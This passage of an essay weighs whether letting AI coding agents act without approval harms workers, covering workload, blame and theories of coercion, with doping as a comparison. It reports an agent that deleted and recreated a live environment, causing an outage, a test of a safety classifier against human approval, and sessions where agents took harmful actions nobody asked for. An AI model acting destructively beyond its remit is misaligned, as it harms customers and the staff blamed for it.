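Professional programmers report a similar gap. The publisher LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering managers in the United States and Europe (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, although 82% said that developers at their organisation still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

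CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't cope. The survey also collected impressions, whereas Balepur and colleagues used test scores. Its answers concern the review of finished code, which a programmer can keep doing after letting the agent run unattended. If the answers are roughly right, though, people can keep a formal check on AI's work and still lose track of what the AI does. The volume of code is probably part of the reason, since two thirds of respondents said that pull requests had grown.

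### Control over pace and workload

In 2025 Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company whose 200 employees had broad access to AI tools. Ye regularly watched people work, attended their meetings and did more than 40 interviews. In a university Q&A by Laura Counts, Ye describes employees who worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked.

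Some of the extra tasks would previously have gone to someone else or not been attempted. People sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled time that used to be breaks. Some ran several agents at once while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. They described the work as exciting, but when they looked back over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

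Ye sees a danger that employees who can do more will produce more, managers will get used to it, and the extra effort will become the normal standard. If so, competitive pressure can start with people who speed up voluntarily and enjoy it, then force colleagues who never wanted to speed up to match them. But Ye presents this as a possibility, and the research is still in progress. Observing one company also can't show how its hours would have changed without AI.

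Giving up approval of an agent's actions could increase or reduce a worker's workload. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' article on the "continual switching of attention" and frequent checking that came with running several threads of work at once. Willison adds that an hour or two of working this way nearly exhausts the day's mental energy. A worker can't run five agents at once if each stops every few seconds for permission, so giving up approval makes this kind of day possible. But it also removes interruptions, so a programmer who left one agent running and went for a walk would have an easier afternoon than one who sat approving its commands.

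Whether the programmer can take a walk in the time saved depends on who decides how that time is used. In Denmark, most chatbot users spend it on other work tasks. Workers therefore lose control over their pace mainly because expectations about output rise. Giving up approval of an agent's actions adds to this loss by raising the amount one person can produce.

### Responsibility without control

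Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. The name comes from the parts of a car that collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

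Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running, yet early headlines blamed human error.

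Elish also applies the idea to self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, public discussion turned to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

A programmer who approves an agent's commands is in a similar position if there are too many to read. Each click makes the programmer formally responsible for a choice the agent made. A programmer who lets the agent work unattended no longer has to click but may still be responsible. LeadDev asked in its survey who is accountable when one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

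A programmer who freely chooses to leave an agent unattended can reasonably answer for the result, just as managers answer for work they delegate to staff. Holding the programmer responsible becomes unfair when the employer sets the pace or the permissions.

Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) cites an IBM survey in which 43% of 8,800 employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. The figure doesn't show how many of them deserved it. Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer interviewed for the article, thinks discipline is appropriate when an employee ignores the company's rules or copies an AI's answer without checking it. She sees it as a different case when an employee followed the rules, checked the information and still made a mistake. This standard is sensible as long as employees have time to check. If a manager sets a target that employees can meet only by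 leaving the AI's work unchecked, they must either miss the target or risk discipline when something goes wrong.

Senior staff report the same mismatch. In another IBM survey (2026), two thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells products for managing AI, and both surveys cover AI in general, not unattended agents specifically.

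Documented cases are rarer than readers might expect from these numbers. The best known began in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to employees who spoke to the *Financial Times*, engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder reports that, by the employees' account, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Gizmodo adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer working with it had broader permissions than usual.

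Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said the problem affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same failure. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior employee who called such outages "entirely foreseeable".

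Amazon has a point, since an agent without those permissions couldn't have deleted anything. But "user error" is an odd name for a fault in access controls, which a company should set up so that one user's mistake does little harm. Calling it that blames a person rather than the product, much as Elish would predict. Amazon's statement doesn't mention any penalty for the engineer. Amazon says it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that it also saw a weakness in its own procedures.

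In another case, a company did punish an employee. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) records that the company fired a developer whose AI-generated code had caused a major failure. The company had strongly encouraged staff to use AI coding tools, and the developer had used them to meet tight deadlines. The record is a short, machine-written summary that doesn't name the company. According to it, the developer deployed the code, so this was probably a failure to check AI's output rather than an action that an agent took alone. Neither case is a clear example of an employee punished for something an agent did without approval.

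### If approval was already a formality

The argument so far has assumed that approval gives workers real control. Anthropic tested this assumption before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

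The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier missed only six of the commands that people stopped. If both had checked every command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. On these figures, a worker who insists on approving every command in addition to the automatic check slows the job down and makes it hardly any safer.

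Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in this result, since customers get more out of agents that run for hours. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project or data of their own to lose. Programmers who know their company's billing database would probably check a command to delete it more carefully. But it would be surprising if they did well, given that Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts.

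The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The agent took serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that manual approval kept people safe. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

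A worker who was already clicking through the prompts therefore loses almost nothing by switching them off. In the worked example, *c* would be close to zero and there would be no trap. The worker might even be better off, with fewer interruptions and no record of having approved a command that nobody could expect them to read.

A worker who stopped reading an agent's prompts before the prompts were removed may have lost something when they stopped reading. They have little to complain about if they stopped out of boredom, but if they stopped because colleagues who skimmed were finishing twice as much, they did lose something to competition. A rule that restored the prompts wouldn't give it back. They would need a lower target, or fewer and better-chosen prompts. Fewer prompts alone might not be enough, since even early in a session, testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands.

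The experiment also measured only one benefit of approval, stopping dangerous commands. It did not test whether people who approve each step understand the result better, as the students who accepted edits file by file seemed to. It also did not cover decisions about what the agent should do. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, and a programmer who could no longer reject plans would lose real control.

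The claim that handing over decisions harms workers holds much better for some workers than for others. It is weak for those who had come to approve the agent's actions by reflex, and stronger for those who read what they approve, work on systems where mistakes have serious consequences, or want a say in the plan. Someone who cares only about keeping their coding skill is objecting to agents in general, and a rule on approvals wouldn't address that.

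### How the losses compare with the harm from drugs

Most of the losses at work look easier to reverse than the permanent damage doping can cause, such as injury to the heart. A programmer can turn approvals back on with a keystroke and reread the code, though that takes longer the more code has piled up. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after losing the AI as before they had it, and the dosimetrists who planned by hand were slower but could still do it. People who never learned to work without AI are in a worse position because they have no earlier skill to recover. Ehsan and colleagues raise the same concern about newer dosimetrists.

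A heavier workload is harder to reverse alone than doping is. An athlete can at least stop taking the drug, but a programmer who slows down still faces the target that everyone's faster work has set. Being fired over an agent's mistake may also do lasting damage to a career.

An athlete who dopes takes most of the medical risk personally. The worker bears the extra hours and the blame, but when nobody understands the billing software, customers get wrong bills and the next programmer has to work with code nobody can explain. In radiation oncology the patient is at risk, and one doctor said the field has no "undo buttons". Where approvals prevent harm to other people, that harm can justify a rule about approvals, and a hospital wouldn't need to show that its dosimetrists wanted the rule. The argument about doping is different because it rests on what athletes want for themselves.

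The losses at work may also be harder to notice than the damage drugs do to athletes. That damage can stay hidden for years too, but doctors know what to look for and can test an athlete's blood or heart. In the hospital study, the usual measures kept improving while staff felt their judgement getting duller. The clearest sign of slower planning came only when someone asked dosimetrists to work without the AI. A hospital could repeat and time that exercise every few months, but it would first have to believe there was a problem to find. When staff raised their worries, one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

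## Whether competitive pressure counts as coercion

A programmer who lets an agent act without approval to keep up with colleagues, and later can't explain how the billing software works, may say there was no choice. If that is literally true, it changes who is responsible for the result. Kiener writes in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who act under coercion usually deserve less blame and that coerced consent is invalid. Coercion also normally implies a coercer, whom a court or regulator could stop.

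### Threats and baselines

In a 2012 debate about employment on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski defined coercion as threatening to do something bad to people unless they do what you want. Scott Anderson, another philosopher in the debate, thought this captured what most theories of coercion have in common, including those of Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, whom theorists usually cite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't count mere disapproval or emotional manipulation as coercion, so a manager who only shows disapproval of a programmer for working slowly isn't coercing them.

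Most later work on coercion starts from Nozick's 1969 article. *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, published by E-International Relations, lists his conditions for coercion. Two of them are that the coercer must make the threat in order to change what the other person does, and that the other person must comply at least partly because of the threat.

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing, and an offer is a proposal to make someone better off for agreeing. Telling them apart requires a baseline to compare the proposal with. Nozick considered two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires, which usually give the same result. For example, a robber's demand for money or life is a threat under either baseline, because the victim would normally keep both and is entitled to both.

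In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, then one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is no beating and no slavery. Nozick used whichever of the two the recipient prefers as the comparison, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

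On Wertheimer's 1987 theory, a proposal is coercive only if it meets two moral conditions. It must be wrongful, and the victim must be morally entitled to give in to it. Kiener illustrates the second condition with a threat to trample someone's flowers unless they kill a person. The threat is wrongful, but it isn't coercive on this theory because no one is morally entitled to kill to save flowers.

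Other philosophers want to define coercion without moral terms. David Zimmerman compares a threat only with what would normally happen. Joel Feinberg looks at how harmful people find their options and how much psychological pressure they feel. Supporters of these views point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, although the threat is legitimate.

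The choice of baseline matters unusually much with AI agents because normal practice is changing so fast. In 2025, an order to let an agent run unattended would have been a departure from how most programmers worked. Once most of them work that way, the same order is an ordinary part of the job and no longer looks like a threat when measured against normal practice, even though what an employer owes its staff may not have changed.

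### Dismissal, promotion and lost contracts

Suppose an employer demands that a programmer use the agent without approvals and will fire the programmer for refusing. A programmer who does good work would normally stay employed, so this is a coercive threat on Zimmerman's view.

On a moralised view like Wertheimer's, whether an employer's pressure counts as coercion depends on whether the employer has the right to make the demand. Kiener contrasts threatening to fire an employee for refusing sex, which is coercion, with threatening to fire one for neglecting their duties, which on this view is not. An order about how to use an agent is usually closer to the second case, since employers generally decide on tools and procedures. The order is harder to defend if the employer also intends to blame the programmer for whatever the agent does.

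Wertheimer's other condition might not be met in some hospital cases. If a manager ordered a dosimetrist to send AI-drafted radiation plans to treatment without looking at them, the dosimetrist might have a duty to refuse, even if it meant losing the job. If so, a dosimetrist who gave in could not plead coercion on Wertheimer's account, because the risk to patients was too great.

A manager who announces that the next promotion will go to whoever produces the most appears to be making an offer, because workers who keep approving their AI agents' actions themselves stay at the same rank and pay. Nobody has a right to a promotion, though staff may have a right to a fair procedure. The announcement looks more like a threat if the company has led careful workers to expect promotion after three years and now withdraws that prospect.

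Some philosophers think offers can be coercive too. Zimmerman holds that an offer is coercive when the person making it actively prevents the other from getting something better, as an employer might by enforcing a contract that bars staff from joining competitors. Feinberg's test is whether refusing leads to an unacceptable consequence. Staying at the same rank is rarely unacceptable, but losing the job is for many people, so a rule that dismisses whoever produces least would be much closer to coercion than a rule that promotes whoever produces most.

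A freelancer who reads every command might charge $300 for a job, while rivals who leave their agents unattended charge $200. The rivals have threatened nobody and may not know that the freelancer exists. Unlike a robber, who wants the victim to comply, they would rather the freelancer didn't copy them, because they gain when competitors stay slow and expensive. The case therefore fails Nozick's condition that the threat must aim to change what the victim does. It also fails more basic tests. Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing, and that circumstances alone aren't enough.

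A client might tell a freelancer, "Match that price or I'll go elsewhere." That is a proposal by a person, and it could leave the freelancer worse off than usual. But clients are normally free to choose whom they hire, so on a moralised view they aren't coercing anyone.

The freelancer may still feel just as trapped as the programmer who faces dismissal. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes theories that focus on how the victim's situation changes from theories that focus on what the coercer does. Whether use is effectively compulsory depends entirely on the worker's situation, so a practice can be effectively compulsory without anyone having coerced the workers who adopt it.

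Zwolinski has since argued that markets do coerce, but to very different degrees. Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a summary of his new journal article, starts from the legal theorist Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state uses force to keep others away from it. Zwolinski replies that by this reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. He keeps Hale's broad definition but denies that all such coercion matters morally. He argues that it matters most in company towns, where one employer controls nearly all the work, and little in competitive markets with a decent safety net.

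On this view, the freelancer's complaint has some weight if a single website supplies all the jobs, and very little if there are many clients and unemployment benefits are good. This seems more useful than a yes-or-no definition for identifying which workers need help. It also means that calling the pressure coercive settles almost nothing, since the word would also apply to the freelancer who loses one bid.

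### The athlete's three choices

The bioethicist Thomas Murray argued in 1983 that pressure from doped rivals is coercive. In *“Natural” Talents and Dedication*, he recalls that athletes and coaches described this pressure to him, although the literature of the time had led him to expect athletes struggling against paternalistic rules. They said that where drugs made a clear difference, as they were sure steroids and amphetamines did, an athlete could compete without them and face almost certain disappointment, take them too, or leave that level of sport. Similarly, a programmer on a fast team can keep approving an AI agent's actions and fall behind, let the agent act without approval, or find another job.

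The obvious objection to calling competitive pressure coercion is that rivals who dope threaten nobody. They make it less attractive to compete without drugs, but so does a rival with naturally stronger legs. The objection applies to work in much the same way, as the freelancer's case shows. It doesn't apply to a manager who sees the faster output of workers who use AI agents and then threatens to dismiss anyone who can't match it.

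Athletes can also leave. Someone who gives up elite cycling can still ride at weekends and earn a living in some other way, so the consequences of refusing to dope are bearable. This objection is much weaker for work, because most people need a wage and a programmer who has to leave programming may lose years of training. But a professional cyclist with a family and no other qualifications may find it harder to leave than a senior programmer with three job offers.

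How hard it is to leave also depends on how many employers make the same demand. A programmer who dislikes unattended agents can work elsewhere if one software company in ten insists on them, but may find no suitable vacancy if nine in ten do. The objection therefore weakens as the practice spreads, even if no single employer becomes stricter.

The comparison with hard training also counts against the appeal to coercion. Live Science's *Why Is Doping Wrong?* points out that harsh training and controlled diets may cause lasting harm, yet nobody objects to the pressure to accept them. If the pressure to dope is coercion, so is the pressure to train. This objection applies fully to work, where programmers have long had to answer alarms at night because others were willing to. A defender of Murray could answer that all of these pressures are coercive and some are justified, but would then need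 a further reason why the pressure to dope, or to leave agents unattended, is unjustified.

A ban on doping also restricts choice, under an explicit threat of suspension. If the objection to permitting drugs is that athletes lose a real option, the ban is open to the same objection, because it takes an option from athletes who would like to use drugs. Similarly, a rule that everyone must approve each action would bind programmers who are happy to let their agents run. At work, though, the two groups may have very different amounts to lose. The rule might slow down an eager programmer, while a reluctant one might lose the job without it. Comparing what each person would lose is therefore more useful than counting lost options.

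Some philosophers of sport accept that the pressure to dope isn't coercion and defend the ban on doping on grounds of fair opportunity. They argue that sporting bodies owe every athlete a fair chance at goods that only those bodies can provide, such as titles and the public admiration that goes with them. If dangerous drugs were allowed, athletes who sensibly protected their health would lose that chance. This argument holds even if nobody coerces athletes and those who dope do so freely. But anyone who makes it has to consider the burden of enforcement, since all athletes must put up with the tests.

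A company that controls promotions resembles a sporting body in this respect, so the argument applies to it fairly well. Much then depends on whether the worker has good reason to hold back. A dosimetrist who insists on checking every dose has a strong claim not to lose out for it. The claim is weaker for a programmer who insists on approving every routine command, if Anthropic is right that an automatic check catches far more dangerous commands than manual approval does.

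The argument applies less well to the open market, where no single body distributes contracts or owes every freelancer a fair chance at them. A site such as Freelancer.com comes closest to being such a body, because it decides what clients see. It could, for example, let freelancers show how they supervise their agents.

### Employers who require drugs and rivals who take them

*Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu 2014) distinguishes two kinds of pressure that Murray treats as one: direct coercion, in which an employer requires staff to take a drug, and indirect pressure, in which people believe they must take it because others do. The paper notes that even without an order, someone who abstains might in practice become ineligible for certain jobs.

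Their main example of direct coercion concerns surgeons. A group of surgeons had suggested that hospitals might one day recommend or even require a drug such as modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that helps tired people stay alert. The group argued that hospitals already make surgeons wash their hands, and that this is a useful form of coercion. If a drug made surgeons less prone to error, the group saw no obvious reason for hospitals to treat it differently.

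Maslen and colleagues answer that people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies and minds, and that an employer would need a compelling reason to override it, which might include preventing severe harm to patients. If a drug were very safe and effective, they think it could be legitimate to require surgeons, pilots and others responsible for people's lives to take it. The evidence they review falls well short of that standard. Modafinil clearly helps people who haven't slept, but results for rested people are mixed, and nobody had studied its long-term use. They also think surgeons are unlikely to have a legal duty to take such drugs, and note that no employer yet requires anyone to take caffeine.

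So on this view, even direct coercion isn't always wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on how much harm the requirement prevents and how much it burdens the worker. The same test could justify an order to use an AI agent, or an order to keep approving its actions, if either made patients much safer.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, allows that indirect competitive pressure might be "a soft form of coercion", but treats it as one of several ways people who enhance themselves may harm others. Another is that they put the unenhanced at a disadvantage. A third is that voluntary use may wear down objections until a government feels free to make enhancement compulsory, much as beliefs about productivity helped to make primary school compulsory.

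An argument based on harm has the advantage of not requiring a threat. Liberals generally accept that society may restrict a voluntary practice if it harms other people, whether or not it coerces them. The programmers who drop their approvals make things worse for a colleague who keeps them, even if they are friendly and don't realize it.

But Douglas doubts that every competitive harm is a reason to hold back. He imagines a student, Jane, who can't afford the latest textbook and takes an enhancing drug that her classmates don't use. This makes her classmates less competitive, but they already had an unfair advantage over her. A programmer who has to pick up children at four and leaves an agent running to match colleagues who stay until seven is in much the same position.

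Douglas adds that enhancement can benefit people who don't use it, for instance through lower prices and faster scientific progress. He concludes that one can't settle the matter without weighing the harms against such benefits. For AI agents, the question is again how much of the gain remains when everyone uses them.

Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026), in *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, extend the worry about indirect pressure to devices that monitor or stimulate the brain. They expect that workers may feel compelled to use these devices to compete with enhanced colleagues, robots and AI agents, even if no employer demands it. A worker competing with an AI agent might enhance their own abilities, or hand more of their work to an agent too.

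### Refusing a pill and refusing software

A worker who refuses to take an enhancement drug can appeal to bodily integrity, the right to decide what others do to one's body. The drug's side effects continue outside work, and some of these drugs can cause dependence. An employer would need a very strong reason to override this objection, which is why even the surgeon's case is hard.

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, ask how far this right extends. They consider an employer who makes staff wear brain-monitoring headsets to improve their concentration. An implant might violate bodily integrity, but a headset doesn't enter the body, so they find it less obvious that requiring one is wrong in itself. They suggest one might compare it to a compulsory training course, which most people accept.

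They find several other possible objections to the headset. It might threaten mental privacy, though teachers are already allowed to tell off a pupil who is plainly daydreaming. It might violate cognitive liberty, a proposed right to be free from unwanted interference with one's brain processes. Staff might also feel that their employer was watching them oppressively or treating them like children.

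Most of these objections are even weaker for an AI agent, because it doesn't enter the body or read the brain. Surveillance remains a problem if the employer monitors how staff use the agent. The comparison with training is imperfect, because a course usually adds to what a worker can do, while an order to stop approving an agent's actions takes a decision away from the worker. But employers also take decisions away from staff when they reorganise a department, and few people think this violates a basic right.

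Using an agent can also change the person. For the clinicians who felt their judgement getting duller, the effect continued outside work. It would be a stretch to call this a violation of bodily integrity, since an accountant's mental arithmetic may also fade after a firm introduces spreadsheets. Workers have a real interest in keeping their skills, and employers should weigh it against other interests, but it doesn't give workers a veto.

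Workers who refuse to hand over authority have better grounds when they object to what the agent might do to other people or to who will take the blame. A dosimetrist can refuse to release a treatment plan that nobody has checked, and a programmer can refuse to sign for code that there was no time to read. An employer can do more to meet these objections than to meet an objection to taking a pill. If the employer took responsibility for the code or assigned someone else to check it, the programmer would have much less reason to refuse. An offer to pay for a pill's side effects wouldn't remove the objection to swallowing it.

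### Whether the predicted drug pressure arrived

People outside philosophy also worry about this pressure. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) covers 40 studies of what students, doctors, parents and others thought about enhancement drugs. Coercion, which in this literature includes the implicit pressure to keep up, was one of the three most common concerns, along with safety and fairness.

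Maier, Liakoni and colleagues surveyed 3,056 students at three universities for *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* (2015). Of these students, 48% thought that unregulated access to cognitive-enhancing drugs would increase the pressure to take them, and 56% thought that drug use might raise the standards universities expect. About 22% had ever taken something to study better, including alcohol or cannabis. For the same purpose, 12% had ever used a prescription drug, and 7% had done so before their last exam.

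Few students seemed to think that other people's drug use gave them a reason to take the drugs themselves. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, fewer than 3% of students thought that taking the drugs was justified just because others did. In the 2015 survey, 77% of those who had never used them said they wouldn't take a drug that gave them an advantage over others, even if it was safe. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf cite another Swiss survey in which more than 90% of students were prepared to try new products that raise IQ, so the wording of such questions evidently matters a lot. Only about one in ten of the students Maier and colleagues contacted took part. A student may also take a drug to keep up with others without believing that their use justifies it.

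The best figures for workers come from Germany. Sattler and von dem Knesebeck (2022), in *Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse*, followed 11,197 employed people for a year. Only 2.6% had used prescription drugs without a medical reason to improve their mental performance in the past 12 months, although nearly a quarter of those users had done so at least 40 times. Of those who reported no such use at the start, 1.7% reported it a year later.

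The researchers expected more drug use among people who put a lot of effort into their jobs for little reward, but found no such link overall. Use was more frequent among people who scored high on overcommitment, a pattern of excessive dedication to work and a strong need for approval. Greater effort went with more drug use in this group and with less among the least committed, so the same demanding job may make some people more likely to use the drugs and others less likely.

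The survey included no question about whether respondents' colleagues took drugs, so it can't measure competitive pressure directly. Respondents may also have hidden their own drug use, even though the survey was anonymous. But if well over nine in ten employees abstain and keep their jobs, taking enhancement drugs has not become effectively compulsory for German workers in general. These data suggest that the pressure many people predicted has stayed small.

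There are good reasons not to expect the same of AI agents. The drugs do little for a rested person, have side effects, and are hard to get without a prescription, and colleagues usually can't see who takes them. Employers, by contrast, often pay for agents and encourage their use, and everyone on a team can see who finishes more. In the Adaptavist survey, 23% of knowledge workers said they used AI to keep pace with colleagues, about nine times the share of German employees who took the drugs for any reason. The 23% covers AI use in general, and nobody has a comparable figure for workers who give up approvals. Still, the drug data suggest that a widespread fear of pressure shouldn't be treated as evidence that the pressure exists.

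### What is wrong with the pressure if nobody coerces

The word "coercion" best describes cases where an employer threatens dismissal, though theories that define coercion in moral terms may not count even these. It is a poor description of cases where workers only face faster colleagues or cheaper rivals. The pressure can still be wrong in other ways, which call for different remedies.

Some competitive pressure is unfair, as when a programmer who supervises an agent carefully loses a promotion because the company counts only output. The company can fix this by changing what it measures. It doesn't need a rule about autonomy, and programmers who prefer to let their agents run can continue to do so.

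Some competitive pressure is better described as domination, which political philosophers understand as being subject to power that someone else can use at will, whether or not they use it. A manager who can double a team's target without consulting anyone has this power over the team. The sticker designers whose management doubled their workload had reason to complain of domination even if no one mentioned dismissal. Anderson's account of coercion, as Kiener summarises it, comes close to this, because it depends on one person using much greater power to limit what another can do. Giving staff a say in targets would reduce the domination even if the targets stayed high.

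Domination by a manager is easier to identify than domination by a market. *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025) examines the philosopher Waheed Hussain's argument that markets are potentially authoritarian because they draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement. The freelancers illustrate this. Each responds to the going rate, and eventually hardly anyone reads the commands, although no one ever considered whether that was a good way to produce billing software. But spreadsheets and email also spread without any public decision, and most people are glad to have them. The lack of a decision is more troubling when the software calculates radiation doses.

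For freelancers who compete on equal terms, the most plausible complaint is that everyone ends up worse off than they could be. Chwang thinks writers on doping have confused this collective argument with simpler, less adequate ones, and the appeal to coercion is probably one of these. Both arguments start with people who would rather not join in, but the collective argument can hold even if no one has done wrong.

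The collective argument does not help a worker who minds handing over authority when the rest of the team gains from it. Nobody has coerced this worker either, but the worker could still fairly ask for something less than a ban, such as a transfer to work where approvals matter or a lower target for slightly lower pay.

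## Whether a worker can freely consent or refuse

Suppose the programmer's employer asks staff to sign a form agreeing that their AI agents may run unattended, and everyone signs. Nobody has threatened anyone, so on most theories this isn't coercion. When an agent later deletes a client's records, or staff complain that their targets have doubled, the employer can point to the signatures. How much the signatures should count as consent depends on what would have happened to someone who refused, and on whether people signed to avoid it.

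### Choosing for lack of an acceptable alternative

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice can be non-voluntary even when nobody coerces the chooser. On her definition, a choice is non-voluntary when someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, which she suggests could be well-being, and not on the chooser's own view.

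She illustrates this with two women. Daisy wants to leave her city, but desert surrounds it and she would die on the journey. Nobody is stopping her, so she is free to go, yet she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy's city has a fence that nobody can cross, but she is happy there and would stay anyway. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily.

A programmer who can turn approvals back on with a keystroke is free in the sense that Daisy is. Whether the programmer hands over authority voluntarily depends on what would follow the keystroke, and three workers in similar jobs can get different answers:

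- **A well-paid engineer** has a year's savings and regular calls from recruiters. She would rather approve her agent's actions, but she leaves it unattended to protect her bonus. She has acceptable alternatives, so her choice is voluntary, though reluctant.
- **A freelancer with debts** needs $2,500 a month for rent, food and repayments. He earns $2,800 with unattended agents, but would earn only $1,900 if he read every command, and he can't find better-paid work. He leaves his agents unattended for that reason alone, so his choice is non-voluntary.
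- **Another freelancer** has the same debts and the same earnings, but finds approvals a nuisance and would switch them off even if careful work paid just as well. Her choice is voluntary.

If a lender cut the indebted man's repayments so that he needed only $1,800 a month, his choice would also become voluntary, even if his rivals' behaviour and the going rate stayed the same. His debt therefore contributes to his problem, along with competition.

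*Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) explains the definition with a case similar to that of the woman who dislikes approvals. A person who would starve without a certain job still does it voluntarily if they would have chosen it even with acceptable alternatives. So to work out how many workers hand over authority non-voluntarily, a researcher would have to find out why they do it, as well as how many have poor alternatives.

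People often act for several reasons at once. Colburn (2008) proposes in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that an act is non-voluntary only if the person does it solely because the other options are unacceptable. By this test, a worker who would have handed over authority for convenience alone does so voluntarily, even if they also feared losing work. The test is clear in principle, but a programmer who has let an agent act without approval for a year may not know which reason would have been enough.

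Whether a worker freely consented affects who should pay when things go wrong. Olsaretti says in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn's paper of the same title, that people can be held responsible for certain costs of their choices only if those choices were voluntary. If the indebted freelancer's agent sends out wrong bills, the client can still expect him to correct them. But his agreement to leave the agent unattended is a weak reason to make him bear the whole loss, especially if the client set a price that left no time for checking.

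### Mistaken beliefs about refusing

People act on their beliefs about their alternatives, and those beliefs may be wrong. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she wrongly thinks his gun is loaded. Another manager, Grace, wrongly thinks the robber's gun is empty but opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. On Olsaretti's definition, Hilda acts non-voluntarily and Grace voluntarily, although only Hilda could have refused safely.

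A programmer may be in Hilda's position. If she leaves approvals off because she expects her manager to dismiss anyone who turns them on, her choice can be non-voluntary even if the manager wouldn't mind. Her employer could easily fix this by telling staff that they may use approvals and keeping that promise when it sets targets.

Workers seem to overestimate some of the risks AI poses to their jobs. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on job openings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it.

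Those workers may still prove right, since they were predicting the next two years. They were estimating the risk that AI would replace them, not the risk of being fired for refusing to use it. But someone who already fears for their job is unlikely to test how their manager would react to slower work.

### What makes an alternative acceptable

Colburn counts an option as unacceptable only if it would burden the person more than anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. That burden can include harm to people whose well-being the person treats as their own, such as their children. Colburn also judges each option on its own merits, so an acceptable option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is much better.

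Under this last condition, a worker can choose voluntarily even under strong competitive pressure. If programmers who approve every action an AI agent takes earn $90,000 and colleagues who don't earn $160,000, few people would turn down the extra money. But those who switch do so voluntarily, because $90,000 is an acceptable income in most places. Falling behind colleagues doesn't make refusal unacceptable unless it leads to something worse, such as dismissal with no comparable job available.

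One possible threshold for free consent is whether people can refuse and still meet their basic needs. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) introduces this threshold with Milo Minderbinder, a character in the novel *Catch-22*, who charges soldiers all their pay for food in his mess halls when their only alternative is to starve. According to the paper, people need an exit option that meets their basic needs, and a basic income is the most effective way to provide one in a modern industrial economy.

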